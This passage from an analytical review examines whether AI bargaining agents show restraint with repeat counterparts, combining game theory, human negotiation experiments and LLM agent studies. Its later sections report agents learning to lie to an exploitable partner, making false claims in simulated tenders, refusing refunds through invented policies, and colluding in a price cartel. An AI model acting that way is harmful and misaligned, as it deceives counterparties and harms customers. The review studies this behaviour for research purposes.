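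Knowing which deal will be the last can also remove the reason to protect trust in earlier deals. Suppose a buyer and a supplier agree on exactly ten deals. In the tenth, the buyer has nothing to lose by bluffing, because the supplier can't respond with worse terms later. A supplier who foresees this will be wary in the tenth deal however the buyer behaved before. The buyer then has no reason to protect the supplier's trust in the ninth deal, and the same reasoning applies to the eighth, and so on back to the first. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this argument rules out cooperation in any round when both players know which round is the last.

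The argument requires a counterpart that reasons backwards from the last deal. The counterpart in the worked example reacts only to bluffs it discovers. If it had a 50 per cent chance of discovering each bluff and there were exactly ten deals, an agent would do best to stay honest for the first eight. Bluffing and honesty would be worth the same in the ninth, and the agent should bluff in the tenth. People don't reliably reason backwards either. Fudenberg and Maskin note that experiments and anecdotes point to cooperation in games with many rounds, even when the end is fixed.

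### Reputations for honesty and for toughness

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, give one reason cooperation can survive a known ending. Players are rarely certain what the other side wants, and a little doubt can be enough to make a reputation valuable. Their main example is a chain store that faces a series of possible rivals, each of which can see how the store treated earlier ones. If a rival enters the market, the store can accept the competition or start a price war that costs both money. When everyone knows that price wars hurt the store, the backward argument applies and every rival enters.

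Now suppose the rivals think there is a 10 per cent chance that the store enjoys price wars. An ordinary store then has a reason to act as if it enjoys them too, because giving in once would show all later rivals that it is weak. If each rival would gain half a point by entering unopposed and lose half a point in a price war, Kreps and Wilson's formulas imply that the first 97 of 100 rivals stay away, and the store's reputation loses its value only near the end.

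The same logic can support an honest reputation. If customers believe a seller may be the kind who never lies, even a seller who would lie for profit has a reason to be honest. But the chain store used its reputation to frighten rivals, and a bargaining agent could do something similar. A buyer known for walking away from anything but a low price may get better offers from every supplier who hears about it. Training on long-run value could therefore make some hard tactics more attractive, particularly visible ones such as refusing to move, even when they lose the present deal. Fudenberg and Maskin show that long games with a fixed end can support any outcome that endless repetition allows, depending on what kind of unusual player others suspect they may be facing.

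People can also exploit a good reputation. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person deciding whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. Reliable behaviour builds credibility, so even someone with bad motives can have a reason to be useful for a while. Sobel also describes when it is advantageous to "cash in on his reputation".

In the worked example with a 50 per cent chance of discovery, a bluff reduces expected later value by 9. Ordinary bluffs gain only 2, so the agent deals honestly. If a large contract arrives on which a bluff would gain 10, the same agent does better by lying. Years of honest small deals would then be weak evidence of how it will behave when the stakes rise, and they would make the lie easier to believe. An agent that correctly maximises long-run value still has this weakness, because it values trust only for the money it will bring.

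### When language models play repeated games

An experiment with language models shows why scoring an agent over several rounds isn't enough. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to play repeated games. In one game, two players divide ten coins each round. Each player gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players send each other one message, then state how many coins they want. If their demands add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to those demands. Both players see the hands and demands before the next round, so each can tell whether the other lied.

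The players do best if they tell the truth and give all the coins to whoever values them more. Each then averages 50 points a round, since each is the one who values them more equally often. If both always demand everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. The researchers trained the models against themselves with a form of GRPO, rewarding each player for its own points across the whole game rather than a single round. The other player also had a record of earlier rounds. The models still ended up demanding everything and averaging about 27.5 points.

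Piche and colleagues attribute such failures to a training method that treats the other player as part of a fixed environment. While the partner is still generous, asking for more coins raises the agent's score. The partner learns to do the same, and once both are greedy, neither gains by holding back alone. In theory, repeated play can also make cooperation stable, but these agents settled into mutual greed.

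The researchers then trained a new agent against a fixed partner, which shows more directly what the agent learns from its counterpart. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI running with little reasoning, the new agent learned to take advantage after about 50 training steps. It sometimes claimed that the coins were worth more to it because scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted. GPT-OSS-120B knew both hands and could see the demands from earlier rounds, but it didn't retaliate.

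Piche and colleagues also ran the test with a fixed partner that they had trained to answer greed with greed and to resume cooperation when the other side did. The new agent couldn't exploit this partner and learned to cooperate with it. Both tests used the same training method and selfish reward, so the difference came from the partner, and a counterpart's memory affects what the agent learns only if the counterpart acts on it.

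In theory, a fixed number of rounds should undermine this kind of cooperation. But Piche and colleagues report no difference between training on games of fixed and random length, so the models may not have reasoned backwards from the end. The games were simple, and the learners in the fixed-partner tests were seven-billion-parameter models. Betrayal would be harder to recognise in negotiations over real contracts.

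### Do models bring norms of fair dealing with them?

Before negotiation training, language models have already learned from human writing, much of which condemns cheating, and their developers have usually trained them to be honest and helpful. An agent might therefore deal fairly out of habit, even if doing so doesn't increase its reward. If the habit were strong enough, the reward's missing term for future deals would matter much less.

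Models tend to cooperate in some games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model that Piche and colleagues tested began with higher average rewards than constant defection would bring, even with the game's name removed and the choices relabelled A and B. But all the models drifted towards defection during training.

We would expect this from the learning rule. A norm gives the model a starting tendency, and training then strengthens or weakens it according to its effect on the score. If fairness lowers the score, the agent will gradually lose it unless something else preserves it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues applied a weak penalty for drifting from the original model, but honesty scores still fell. Habits that don't lower the score face no such pressure. In the coin game, models trained against themselves kept telling the truth about their hands while demanding all the coins. They didn't need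 to lie, because their demands alone secured the points. The agent trained against GPT-OSS-120B could gain points by lying, and it learned to do so.

Courtesy seems to survive for the same reason. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, training raised the share of messages with phrases such as "final offer" or "non-negotiable" from 3 to 23 per cent in haggling over second-hand goods, and from 2 to 43 per cent in negotiations over a job. The agents generally remained polite while using these phrases. The phrases may have been true, since counting them doesn't show whether the agents could still have made concessions.

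It's also unclear how fair the models are before training. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, without training them. When one side knew both price limits and the other knew only its own, the better-informed side's average honesty score was between 1.01 and 1.26, well below 2, the score for merely withholding information. These agents were already misleading their counterparts before any training on deal value.

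The models' dishonesty didn't get them better prices either. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that knew both sides' limits took about 29 per cent of the surplus on average, while the less informed buyer took 70 per cent. The seller would have done better by calculating selfishly. The models may just have been imitating how people haggle, since human writing is full of sellers who claim they can't go any lower.

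## How much do these tactics cost people in later dealings?

In experiments, people who discover a lie reject more of the liar's later offers, and a reputation for toughness reduces the two sides' combined gains. How much a principal would lose is less certain. The previous section's example assumed that a discovered bluff cuts the value of each later deal from 5 to 3, and laboratory games provide only a rough check on that figure. Some evidence also suggests that deception can help. People who feigned interest got better deals, and in one test people were more willing to accept a liar's offer than the same offer from an honest opponent.

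### Feelings after a deal

Most bargaining experiments can't measure later harm because they end when the negotiation does. In the usual design, which Hart and Schweitzer (2020) describe in *Getting to less*, strangers prepare, negotiate, reach a deal or an impasse, and part ways. To assess the relationship, researchers mostly ask participants how they feel before they leave.

A common tool for this is the Subjective Value Inventory, a questionnaire that Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006) developed in *What do people value when they negotiate?*. They asked students, practitioners and members of the public what mattered in negotiations, and sorted the answers into 20 categories. Negotiation theorists then grouped these under four headings: feelings about the outcome, oneself, the process and the relationship. A buyer who pays $1.90 for the rice might dislike the price, feel foolish for agreeing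 to it, think the seller never listened, or decide not to trust the seller again. The Program on Negotiation's *The Value of Satisfaction* explains that even the first heading covers a feeling, such as the sense of having won.

These feelings predict later results. *The objective value of subjective value* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft, 2010), a two-round negotiation study, found that negotiators with higher subjective value after the first round earned more in the second, and that the two sides' combined result was also higher. Both findings held after the researchers adjusted for first-round earnings. Subjective value also predicted whether people wanted to negotiate with the same counterpart again, but their earnings did not.

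That last result affects the long-run formula, which treated the continuation probability δ as fixed. If unhappy counterparts are less willing to come back, a harsh tactic reduces the number of later deals as well as the value of each one.

It's less clear that a counterpart's bad feelings hurt the offender. Negotiators who felt good after the first round did better themselves in the second. Suppose two parties would normally split 100 points evenly, but one still resents the last deal. If the total falls to 90 and the resentful side gets 40, the offender still gets the usual 50. The study is also correlational, so an easy-going temperament could explain both the good mood and the good result.

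### When a lie comes to light

*Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining* (Boles, Croson and Murnighan, 2000) reports the experiment closest to a bluff followed by another deal. A proposer offered to split a sum of money with a responder, who could accept or take a small outside payment and leave the proposer with nothing. Each pair bargained four times, over $27, $47, $25 and $13. In some pairs, the responder knew only that the sum was between $10 and $50. The two exchanged messages, so a proposer with $47 could pretend to have much less.

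After the second round, some responders learned the true amounts. Those who discovered a lie rejected the liar's later offers more often than they rejected similar offers from truthful proposers. They also rejected the liar's offers more often than did responders who had been lied to but never found out, so the extra rejections came with discovering the lie rather than with the lie alone.

Punishing a liar in this game costs the responder money too. In the third round, a responder who turned down $8 out of $25 would get the $5 outside payment instead, losing $3, and the proposer would lose $17.

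Being exposed changed liars' behaviour very little, although Boles and colleagues had expected them to make amends with larger offers. Proposers were also most deceptive when they had the most to gain, much as Sobel's theory of credibility would suggest.

*Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) followed trust for longer, in a game without haggling. Each of 262 people received $6 a round and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. The experimenters scripted the partner to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the next five. Half of the participants also received a false promise before each of the first two rounds. The first was "If you pass to me I'll return $12 to you."

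Selfishness without lies did little lasting damage. Once the partner began returning half, most people came to trust it. People who had received the false promises regained less trust. In the researchers' model, the two groups were equally likely to pass the money in round three, just after the second betrayal, but by round six the group that had received false promises was 36 percentage points less likely to pass it. The researchers project a long-run gap of 37 points.

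The partner could also promise, before round three, to return $9 every time. The table shows what a partner following each script would have earned, given how often participants passed the money. Each row is based on data from about 30 people.

| Partner's script | Rounds 1–2, per round | Rounds 3–6, per round | Total for six rounds | Later rounds, per round (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, no messages | $8.30 | $5.20 | $37.40 | $8.04 |
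| Selfish with false promises | $12.92 | $3.31 | $39.08 | $4.71 |
| Selfish, then a promise to reform | $9.24 | $7.77 | $49.56 | $8.07 |
| Selfish with false promises, then a promise to reform | $11.70 | $4.25 | $40.40 | $5.43 |

A liar who did not promise to reform was still $1.68 ahead after six rounds because the early lies had brought in so much. A projected loss of $3.33 a round would erase that lead in the next round. An agent judged on six deals could therefore look better for having lied, even if it had already damaged the relationship.

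Lying cost partners more when they wanted a fresh start. A promise to reform worked well for a partner who had only been selfish, but people gave it little weight when it came from a liar. Over six rounds, the selfish partner who made this promise earned about $9 more than the liar who made it. Part of that gap may be chance, since the two selfish partners behaved identically in the first two rounds and their earnings still differed by 94 cents a round.

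Schweitzer and colleagues note that their design made trust easier to recover than it often is in life. Participants couldn't leave, and they saw the partner's good behaviour even in rounds when they kept their money. A supplier who drops a customer never learns whether the customer has reformed. But the experiment may also overstate the harm of a bargaining bluff. The partner twice broke a plain promise about its next move within minutes of making it. A false claim about a reservation price concerns a hidden number, and the listener may half expect it to be false.

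### A tough reputation

Tinsley, O'Connor and Sullivan (2002), in *Tough guys finish last*, found that a tough reputation can make the other side fight, whereas Kreps and Wilson's chain store profits from looking tough because its rivals stay away. They had relative novices bargain by email with more experienced negotiators, and told half of the novices that their counterpart was an expert in distributive bargaining. These novices judged their counterparts' intentions more harshly, and used more tactics for claiming value and fewer for creating it. The two sides gained less together than pairs in which the novice had not been told this.

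The experienced negotiators normally took more for themselves than the novices did, but they lost that advantage when they were labeled tough. This is better evidence of harm to the offender than a correlation with feelings, because the researchers invented the label and didn't base it on anything the negotiators had done.

For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show how many extreme opening offers it takes to earn such a reputation. The chain store's rivals could stay away, but the novices had to reach a deal with the person in front of them or get none. A buyer with many eager suppliers might still profit from looking tough.

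### Less work after the handshake

A counterpart can also respond after signing by putting less effort into the job. Hart and Schweitzer tested this with 211 people who each played a worker. The workers believed their employer was another participant, but it was a confederate following a script. Some workers received a fixed wage of 250 points. The others haggled with an employer who opened at 150 points and rose to a final offer of 250, which most of them got.

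The workers then had up to seven minutes to count the letter "e" in strings of text. Their pay was already settled, but each correct count earned the employer 5 points. Workers with the fixed wage completed 34.2 strings on average, while those who had haggled completed 24.7. The 9.5-string difference was worth about 48 points to the employer, nearly a fifth of the wage. To come out ahead, the employer would have had to haggle the wage below about 202 points without reducing the workers' effort any further.

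In a second experiment with 162 people, the work was writing short essays. Those who had haggled wrote 96.4 words on average, compared with 132.6 for the others, though the essays were about equally readable. Hart and Schweitzer report that negotiation can also reduce effort when people bargain face to face or over several issues.

One proposed explanation for the drop in work is that haggling created a sense of conflict. Workers who had haggled were more likely to see the employer as a competitor, and those who saw more conflict did less work. But the workers answered questions about conflict after the task, so some may have described the employer as an opponent to justify having done little.

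However, the two experiments compared workers who negotiated with workers who didn't, and everyone who negotiated faced the same low opening offer. We therefore can't tell how much of the harm came from the low offer and how much from having to bargain at all. A polite agent that negotiates over something people used to buy at a fixed price might cause some of the same harm.

Hart and Schweitzer cite earlier work on the effects of harshness itself, which found that extreme offers, small concessions and displays of anger leave people less satisfied and less willing to deal with the same counterpart again. Most of that evidence comes from questionnaires, but some studies observed behaviour. Campagna, Mislin and colleagues (2016), for instance, found that people who had faced an angry counterpart were more likely to abandon the agreed deal for a competing offer. A training program that computes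 the reward at the moment of agreement would count such a deal as a success.

Losing out in an earlier exchange has similar effects. Mislin, Boumgarden and colleagues (2015) found in *Accounting for reciprocity in negotiation and social exchange* that earlier profitable or unprofitable dealings changed people's motives, their feelings towards a counterpart and their opening positions in a complex negotiation. They describe this as a motive to settle scores. A counterpart who did badly may therefore open the next negotiation with a different demand, even if nobody lied to them.

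### Feigned interest paid off

*A nasty but effective negotiation strategy* (O'Connor and Carnevale, 1997) used a simulated negotiation to study the closest human parallel to the Deal or No Deal dialogue. Suppose a buyer and a seller both prefer delivery on Monday, but the seller doesn't know that the buyer does. The buyer can pretend to want Friday, agree to Monday as if it were a concession, and ask for a lower price in return. The buyer loses nothing by giving up Friday, just as the Facebook agent lost nothing by giving up the books.

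Participants used the trick in 28 per cent of their negotiations, and it led to favourable outcomes. Some lied outright about what they preferred. Others kept quiet when the counterpart offered what they wanted, and let the counterpart think it was a concession. People who cared mainly about their own result were more likely to use the trick, and a single-deal reward gives an agent the same motive. The trick was less common when both sides realised that they wanted the same thing.

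Those gains came from the deal in which people used the trick, so they don't show what happens if the counterpart finds out later. In *The Misrepresentation Game*, Gratch, Nazari and Johnson (2016) studied how such a lie feels to a counterpart who doesn't find out, to learn how a software agent could claim most of the value while still seeming fair.

In their example, two people divide three apples and three oranges. The man values every piece of fruit at $5. The woman values each apple at $10 and doesn't want the oranges. If both are honest, the fair division gives him the oranges and one apple and gives her the other two apples, so each gains $20. Instead, the woman claims to like all the fruit equally. He then thinks an even split can give them at most $15 each, and happily takes the three oranges. She gets all three apples, worth $30 to her.

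Gratch and colleagues use the term "fixed-pie lie" for pretending to have exactly the same preferences as the counterpart. The lie is easy to believe because people often assume that whatever one side gains, the other loses.

In the test, 75 people recruited online each read a dialogue about dividing fruit and judged the opponent's final offer. The offer was the same for everyone, but the opponent's statements about its preferences differed.

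| Opponent's statements | Accepted the offer | Fairness (1–5) | Satisfaction (1–5) | Trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-pie lie | 88% | 3.73 | 3.73 | 3.15 |
| Honest | 58% | 2.81 | 3.12 | 3.04 |
| No information | 56% | 3.04 | 3.26 | 3.19 |

Honesty made the offer less attractive because it let people see how much the opponent was keeping. The differences in trust were negligible. An honest opponent would have had to offer more to get the same acceptance rate, so honesty leaves a principal with less from the current deal. Rewarding agents for satisfied counterparts, in the hope of making them considerate, would also have favoured the liar here.

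The evidence is limited because the study had only about 25 people for each kind of dialogue, an imaginary opponent and no later deal. Gratch and colleagues also explain how the lie could come out. The man could offer to take the apples and give her the oranges. Someone who liked all fruit equally wouldn't mind, but the woman would get nothing she wants, so she would have to accept a bad deal or contradict herself. If a company's agent tells different lies to different customers, they can also find out by comparing what they were told. An agent that handles thousands of negotiations may therefore be more likely to be caught than one person at a market stall, so it would take fewer repeat deals for honesty to become the better strategy.

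### The bluffs that people accept

Many negotiators expect some bluffing, and a tactic they expect may cause little resentment. Boles and colleagues observe that many people consider deceit permissible, or at least probable, in negotiations. *Promoting Honesty in Negotiation* describes a common belief that skilful bluffing and exaggeration help negotiators succeed.

Gratch and colleagues cite the American Bar Association's code of conduct, which forbids lawyers to misrepresent facts but doesn't treat statements about price or value in a negotiation as facts. The reasoning is that people expect some "puffing". Under that convention, "I can't go below $2.30" might pass as normal haggling, but a false claim that the bread was baked this morning would not. Others object that puffing still harms the person who believes it.

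The convention that everyone bluffs protects an agent less than it seems to. Responders in the experiment by Boles and colleagues punished lies about the amount of money available, which is close to the kind of number negotiators commonly hide. They may well have accepted bluffing in the abstract but still objected when they learned that a particular partner had $47 and pretended otherwise.

People who accept these tactics may also start using them. Boles and colleagues cite research by Lewicki and Spencer (1990) in which negotiators who expected a competitive counterpart rated more tactics as ethical and were more willing to use them. A supplier who expects an agent to bluff may stay and bluff in return without complaining. The principal would then lose reliable information about the supplier's costs and priorities.

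It may also be hard to encourage only the accepted tactics. *Conflict Frames and the Use of Deception* (2005) leaves open whether ethical and unethical competition can be separated in practice. Hart and Schweitzer cite it and later work for the finding that people who see a negotiation as a battle for dominance use more of both kinds of tactics.

People can also deceive with true statements, which doesn't fit the usual idea of a bluff. *Artful Paltering*, by Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, distinguishes this practice from making false statements and from staying silent about relevant facts. A rule that forbids false claims about limits would not prevent it.

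### Where the evidence of harm is strongest

Of the four tactics, bluffing has the best evidence of later harm, though that evidence covers only bluffs the counterpart discovers. Boles and colleagues observed people punishing discovered lies in repeated bargaining, and Schweitzer and colleagues found that selfish behaviour did more damage when lies accompanied it.

The evidence that exploitation harms later dealings is weaker. A bad deal affects how people open the next negotiation, but participants in the trust game largely forgave selfishness once it stopped. Training that keeps rewarding exploitation gives the agent no reason to stop, so trust may not recover as well as it did in that game.

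Hard anchoring comes third of the four tactics, although it's the easiest to notice. People say that extreme offers make them less willing to deal again, and a tough reputation reduces joint gains. No experiment has varied only the opening offer and then followed the same pair into another deal. Hart and Schweitzer came close by measuring behaviour after the agreement, but their comparison group didn't bargain.

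Of these tactics, feigned interest has the least evidence of later harm, and there is good evidence that it gets negotiators better deals at the time. The limited evidence of harm may reflect what researchers chose to measure. A counterpart who discovered the feigned interest could react as badly as one who catches any other lie, but neither O'Connor and Carnevale nor Gratch and colleagues report testing this.

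### When one side is an AI

None of these experiments compared a human counterpart with an AI. Hart and Schweitzer's workers and the players in the trust game believed that another person had treated them badly. Their reactions may depend on that belief, since people care about intentions. Someone who knows a program made an insulting offer might dismiss it as a software quirk. They might also blame the company that chose to use the program, and a company is easier to avoid than a single rude employee. We can't tell from these experiments which reaction is more common.

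The harm described above comes mostly from feelings such as resentment and distrust, so it may not carry over to AI counterparts. In the MIT tournament, language models' ratings of signed deals barely depended on the other agent's style, and GPT-OSS-120B didn't retaliate in the coin game. If counterparts like these became common, bad treatment could hurt later dealings much less than it does among people.

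The harm to later dealings could also be larger, because software can keep every message and price, compare what a seller told two different customers, and propose Gratch and colleagues' swap in every negotiation. People don't hold a bluff against a seller if they never discover it, but a purchasing system that checks old claims against later prices may catch bluffs that people would miss. If a manager still decides whether to renew the contract, they can read the transcript.

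## Do AI agents bargain with more restraint when they meet the same counterpart again?

Meeting the same counterpart again doesn't by itself make AI agents bargain with more restraint. An agent gains from restraint only if something carries over between deals, the other side responds to how the agent treated it, and the agent's objective covers the later deals too. Most experiments with repeated deals leave out at least one of these conditions. In one simulated year of trading, for example, suppliers never penalize a customer for how it treated them earlier, so an agent does best by pushing for a lower price at every reorder.

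### Trust scores that carry over

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) studies a project negotiation between five parties, including a delivery company and a city transport department. One of the five is a saboteur that secretly wants the talks to fail but poses as an ordinary negotiator. The parties must settle five issues with four options each. Of the 1,024 possible packages, only seven to ten suit all four honest parties. The parties take turns proposing a package, which passes if four of the five accept it. If none passes within 15 rounds, each party gets only what it could have had without a deal.

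The same five parties play 20 games, each about a new project. After each game, every agent reads the public record and gives each of the others a private trust score between 0 and 1. The transcripts don't carry over, so these scores are the agents' only memory of earlier games. In a comparison condition, the agents keep no scores, so each game is in effect a first meeting.

By the fifth game, the agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5 per cent of assessments in the main setting. Among offers that beat the voter's own alternative, they also accepted those from trusted proposers more often than those from distrusted ones, by 9 to 40 percentage points. Behaving badly in one game could therefore make a party's offers less likely to be accepted in the next.

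But the scores alone didn't lead to significantly more deals. Agreement rose only when the researchers added advice on how to use trust, and it rose most for xAI's Grok-4.1-Fast. The table shows how often Grok agents reached a deal in a setting with one hard bargainer, three more accommodating parties and the saboteur. Without trust scores, they reached one in 45.5 per cent of games.

| How agents worked out trust | Scores without advice | The same scores, with advice | Advice throughout |
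|---|---|---|---|
| A formula applied to good and bad acts the agent counted | 35.5% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| A fixed list of five measures | 37.0% | 65.0% | 58.0% |
| The agent's own criteria | 45.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |

The middle column isolates the effect of the advice, because the researchers gave new agents the scores that agents in the first column had formed. The advice raised agreement by 16.5 to 30.5 points without any improvement in the scores. Sarker and colleagues call the agreement lost without the advice the trust–agreement gap. Some of the gain may have come from the advice alone. Agents given the same advice with random scores reached 55.5 per cent agreement, up from 45.5, although that rise could be chance. In a second setting, with two hard bargainers, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash formed more accurate scores than Grok but showed no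 clear gain from the advice in either setting.

Many talks failed because an honest hard bargainer and the saboteur both rejected a good offer, and two rejections were enough to block it. The hard bargainer usually knew who the saboteur was. But in its private reasoning, it recognised in only 0.8 per cent of such cases that the saboteur's refusal made its own vote decisive.

These hard bargainers provide a fairly direct test of restraint, because every agent with trust scores was told in its prompt that the others were scoring it too. In the setting with two hard bargainers, Grok's hard bargainers rejected 80.9 per cent of offers that beat their alternatives without trust scores, and 80.9 to 82.0 per cent when every agent kept them. Gemini's rejected fewer under some scoring methods, by about five percentage points at most. With advice, Grok's rate fell to between 72.1 and 76.6 per cent,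 but the advice was that an acceptable deal backed by trusted parties was probably close to the best available, so the agents softened after being told when to settle.

The agents' goal may explain why knowing that others were scoring them made so little difference. The prompt asked each honest party to end "this negotiation" with the highest score it could. An agent with that goal has no reason to protect its reputation for the next game. Sarker and colleagues didn't test a goal that covered all 20 games.

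Agents can also use some relationship-damaging tactics without lowering their trust scores. Under the instructions for counting good and bad acts, firmness, rejections and unmet demands don't count against a party on their own, while broken commitments and unexplained reversals do. Agents that chose their own criteria gave 73 to 77 per cent of the weight to consistency and willingness to compromise. Some hard bargainers took the saboteur's constant refusals as a sign that it was predictable and reliable. Because each party's limit stays secret, a party that bluffs about it consistently could keep a good score for all 20 games.

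### A year of reorders

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a goal that covers later deals as well as the current one. Each agent starts with ¥100,000, runs up to four online shops for a simulated year, and tries to finish with as much money as possible. It buys all its stock by haggling with suppliers in a chat, often going back to the same supplier for the same product. The study ran the simulation five times with each of eighteen models.

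In this simulation, how an agent treats a supplier on one order doesn't affect the supplier's pricing on later orders. A fixed program makes every pricing decision, and a language model only puts the decisions into words. The language model receives the record of earlier orders, so a supplier can mention them, but the program doesn't use them. Each new order starts a negotiation with the same hidden minimum price and nearly the same opening quote. Suppliers close down after a preset number of orders, between 10 and 20, regardless of how the agent treated them.

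Fan and colleagues had a good reason for this design. If a language model set the prices, results would vary by chance from run to run, and an eloquent agent might talk a supplier into selling below its minimum. But the design also means that an agent faces no later consequences for treating a supplier badly, just as it faces none when a training program resets the counterpart.

Pressing harder is then profitable. A supplier never sells below its minimum and the minimum never changes, so each price it accepts shows that it can go at least that low. Fan and colleagues say that the set-up therefore rewards an agent for reopening at or below the best price it has won so far. One supplier of a herbal medicine, with a minimum of ¥101.27 and a standard quote of ¥149.81, had once sold 50 units at ¥103.11 each. Getting that price again instead of the quote would save the agent ¥2,335 on another 50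 units, with no later penalty. A real supplier that a customer had pushed to within 2 per cent of its minimum might well look for other customers.

The buyer in that case was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It offered ¥102, cited the earlier price, and then called ¥110 its final offer before accepting ¥116.74. People who dealt with this buyer regularly would learn that it accepts prices above its final offers, but this supplier couldn't learn that.

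Extreme offers also carry little risk. A supplier can end a negotiation only from the fifth round on, and only if the offer is below the supplier's minimum. Even then, the agent can start a new negotiation for the same product. Honest suppliers walked away from one of 12,060 completed negotiations. Within a negotiation, they hold firmer when the agent concedes quickly, but that also teaches the agent to concede less.

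Most models failed to take advantage of this. For 16 of the 18, repeat orders cost more relative to the best price already won than they would have if the same prices had come in random order. That isn't evidence of consideration for suppliers, because the agents may have forgotten the earlier prices. Old conversations drop out of an agent's working memory, and only about 2 per cent of the agents' actions involved the notes that could have preserved past prices. Fan and colleagues suggest forgetting as one explanation but don't test it against others.

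Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, a model from the Alibaba team that built the benchmark, showed the clearest improvement, as it kept bargaining prices down over repeated orders. On this measure, an agent that chose to pay a little more to keep a good supplier would seem not to have learned.

The agents were also bad at avoiding suppliers who cheated them. About a quarter of the suppliers are frauds that inflate prices, deliver too little or send defective goods. Of the agents' 1,141 deals with frauds, 943 involved a supplier and product that the agent dealt with at least twice. For 17 of the 18 models, frauds accounted for a larger share of completed negotiations late in the year than early on. Defective goods are hard to trace because the warehouse mixes stock from different suppliers, but an agent can spot a short delivery by comparing the delivery notice with the order. If such agents served as partners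 in training, a learner could cheat them repeatedly with little penalty, much as the learner in the coin game did with GPT-OSS-120B.

### Tenders in which no client finds out

Agents can become less honest if they learn only what wins from experience. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, had pairs of agents compete for contracts in 50 simulated tenders. In one, a clothing brand needs a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder can meet the budget but needs 21 days, and the other can finish in 10 days but charges at least $6,500, so neither can honestly promise what the client wants. The client is another language model, GPT-4o, which sees only what the bidders write.

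*Chinese-powered AI agents show the same deception as their US rivals* (Stan, 2026) reports on a Reuters review that covered this experiment. According to the article, agents running on three Chinese models made at least one false statement in 84 to 88 per cent of rounds, and their lies increased by 12 to 20 percentage points after they learned from earlier rounds. The 84 to 88 per cent range matches the paper's results for bidders with no instructions about deception. The range for American models was similar, at 86 to 94 per cent.

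The smaller of the two reported increases in false claims is safer to rely on. The share of tenders with at least one false claim rose by only 4 to 8 points, to between 92 and 94 per cent for the Chinese models, and couldn't have risen much further. The share of an agent's messages that contained a falsehood rose more, but the figures from before learning are inconsistent with the first measure. They come from tenders in which each bidder sends one message, so the two shares should be identical, yet the paper gives 52 per cent of messages and 88 per cent of tenders for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview.

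After a tender, each agent found out whether it had won, read the client's comments, and rewrote its strategy once. The underlying model didn't change. The client never found out whether the winner could do the work, so nobody missed a deadline, left a bad review or refused to hire the same bidder again. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation may not capture long-term effects on reputation. The experiment shows agents adapting to repeated tenders, but it doesn't show how they would treat a client who remembers them.

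The results also don't firmly establish that lying won contracts. Qwen's success rate rose from 8 to 44 per cent after it revised its strategy. But before learning, no model won more than 12 per cent of single-message tenders as either first or second bidder. Most of those tenders therefore had no winner, although the client was instructed to choose one.

In another version, the researchers told agents not to lie because getting caught would ruin their reputation. A smaller share of these bidders' messages, about 40 per cent, contained false claims. Yet Gemini and Kimi, two of the three models tested, averaged more than five false claims per tender, compared with roughly 3.7 for agents free to choose their own approach. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as a sign of greater rhetorical effort, but they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims. The warning also conflicted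 with the agents' other instructions, which permitted misrepresentation if it helped them win, and no client in the experiment could catch them lying.

### Refused refunds and a price cartel

Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes an experiment by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School, who worked with the AI safety company Andon Labs. They tested twenty models as agents running a simulated vending-machine business. Each started with $500 and a small stock of snacks and drinks, and had to maximise profit over a year. The researchers neither told the agents to cut corners nor forbade it.

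Some agents refused refunds by claiming that defects were normal variation in the product, and others cited company policies they had made up. The simulation charged agents for the text they generated, so thinking about a complaint cost money. In their reasoning logs, the agents went from deciding refunds carefully to dismissing most requests, often without review.

This may have been short-sighted if refused customers stayed away or warned others, since the agents may then have lost more than they saved. The saving was real if those customers kept buying as much as before. Harvard Gazette doesn't report how customers reacted, or whether suppliers could respond to bad treatment. In Vending-Bench 2, another year-long simulation from Andon Labs, language models play the suppliers, so they could at least object. But Fan and colleagues criticise such suppliers as unpredictable and easy to manipulate.

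In some runs of the Harvard experiment, four rival agents shared a market and could email one another and respond to each other's actions. Three of them formed a cartel to agree on prices and named it the Bay Street Triumvirate. The cartel broke up when one member discovered that another was undercutting the rest and called this a "declaration of war".

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) quotes a similar proposal from a simulated Bay Street market. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 emailed one running on Gemini 3 Pro that several operators were discussing prices "to keep margins healthy for everyone", and suggested $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. The Claude agent had planned in its private reasoning to contact its rival about pricing.

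Members of a cartel show restraint toward each other, since each gives up sales it could win by charging less, but their customers pay higher prices. Repeated-game theory allows for this kind of cooperation as readily as for honest dealing with a supplier. These individual episodes don't show how often agents fixed prices or kept to an agreement, but they suggest that an agent can show restraint toward rivals who can hurt it while treating customers badly.

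### When the other side can make bad treatment costly

The table compares these experiments with the coin-dividing game that Piche and colleagues used, in the version where a trained partner responded to greedy play by playing greedily too.

| Experiment and counterpart | What carries over | Can the counterpart respond to past treatment? | What the agent tries to maximise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarker and colleagues, other parties | Trust scores | Yes, by rejecting later proposals | Its score in the present game |
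| Fan and colleagues, suppliers | The agent's notes and the supplier's order history | No | Money at the end of the year |
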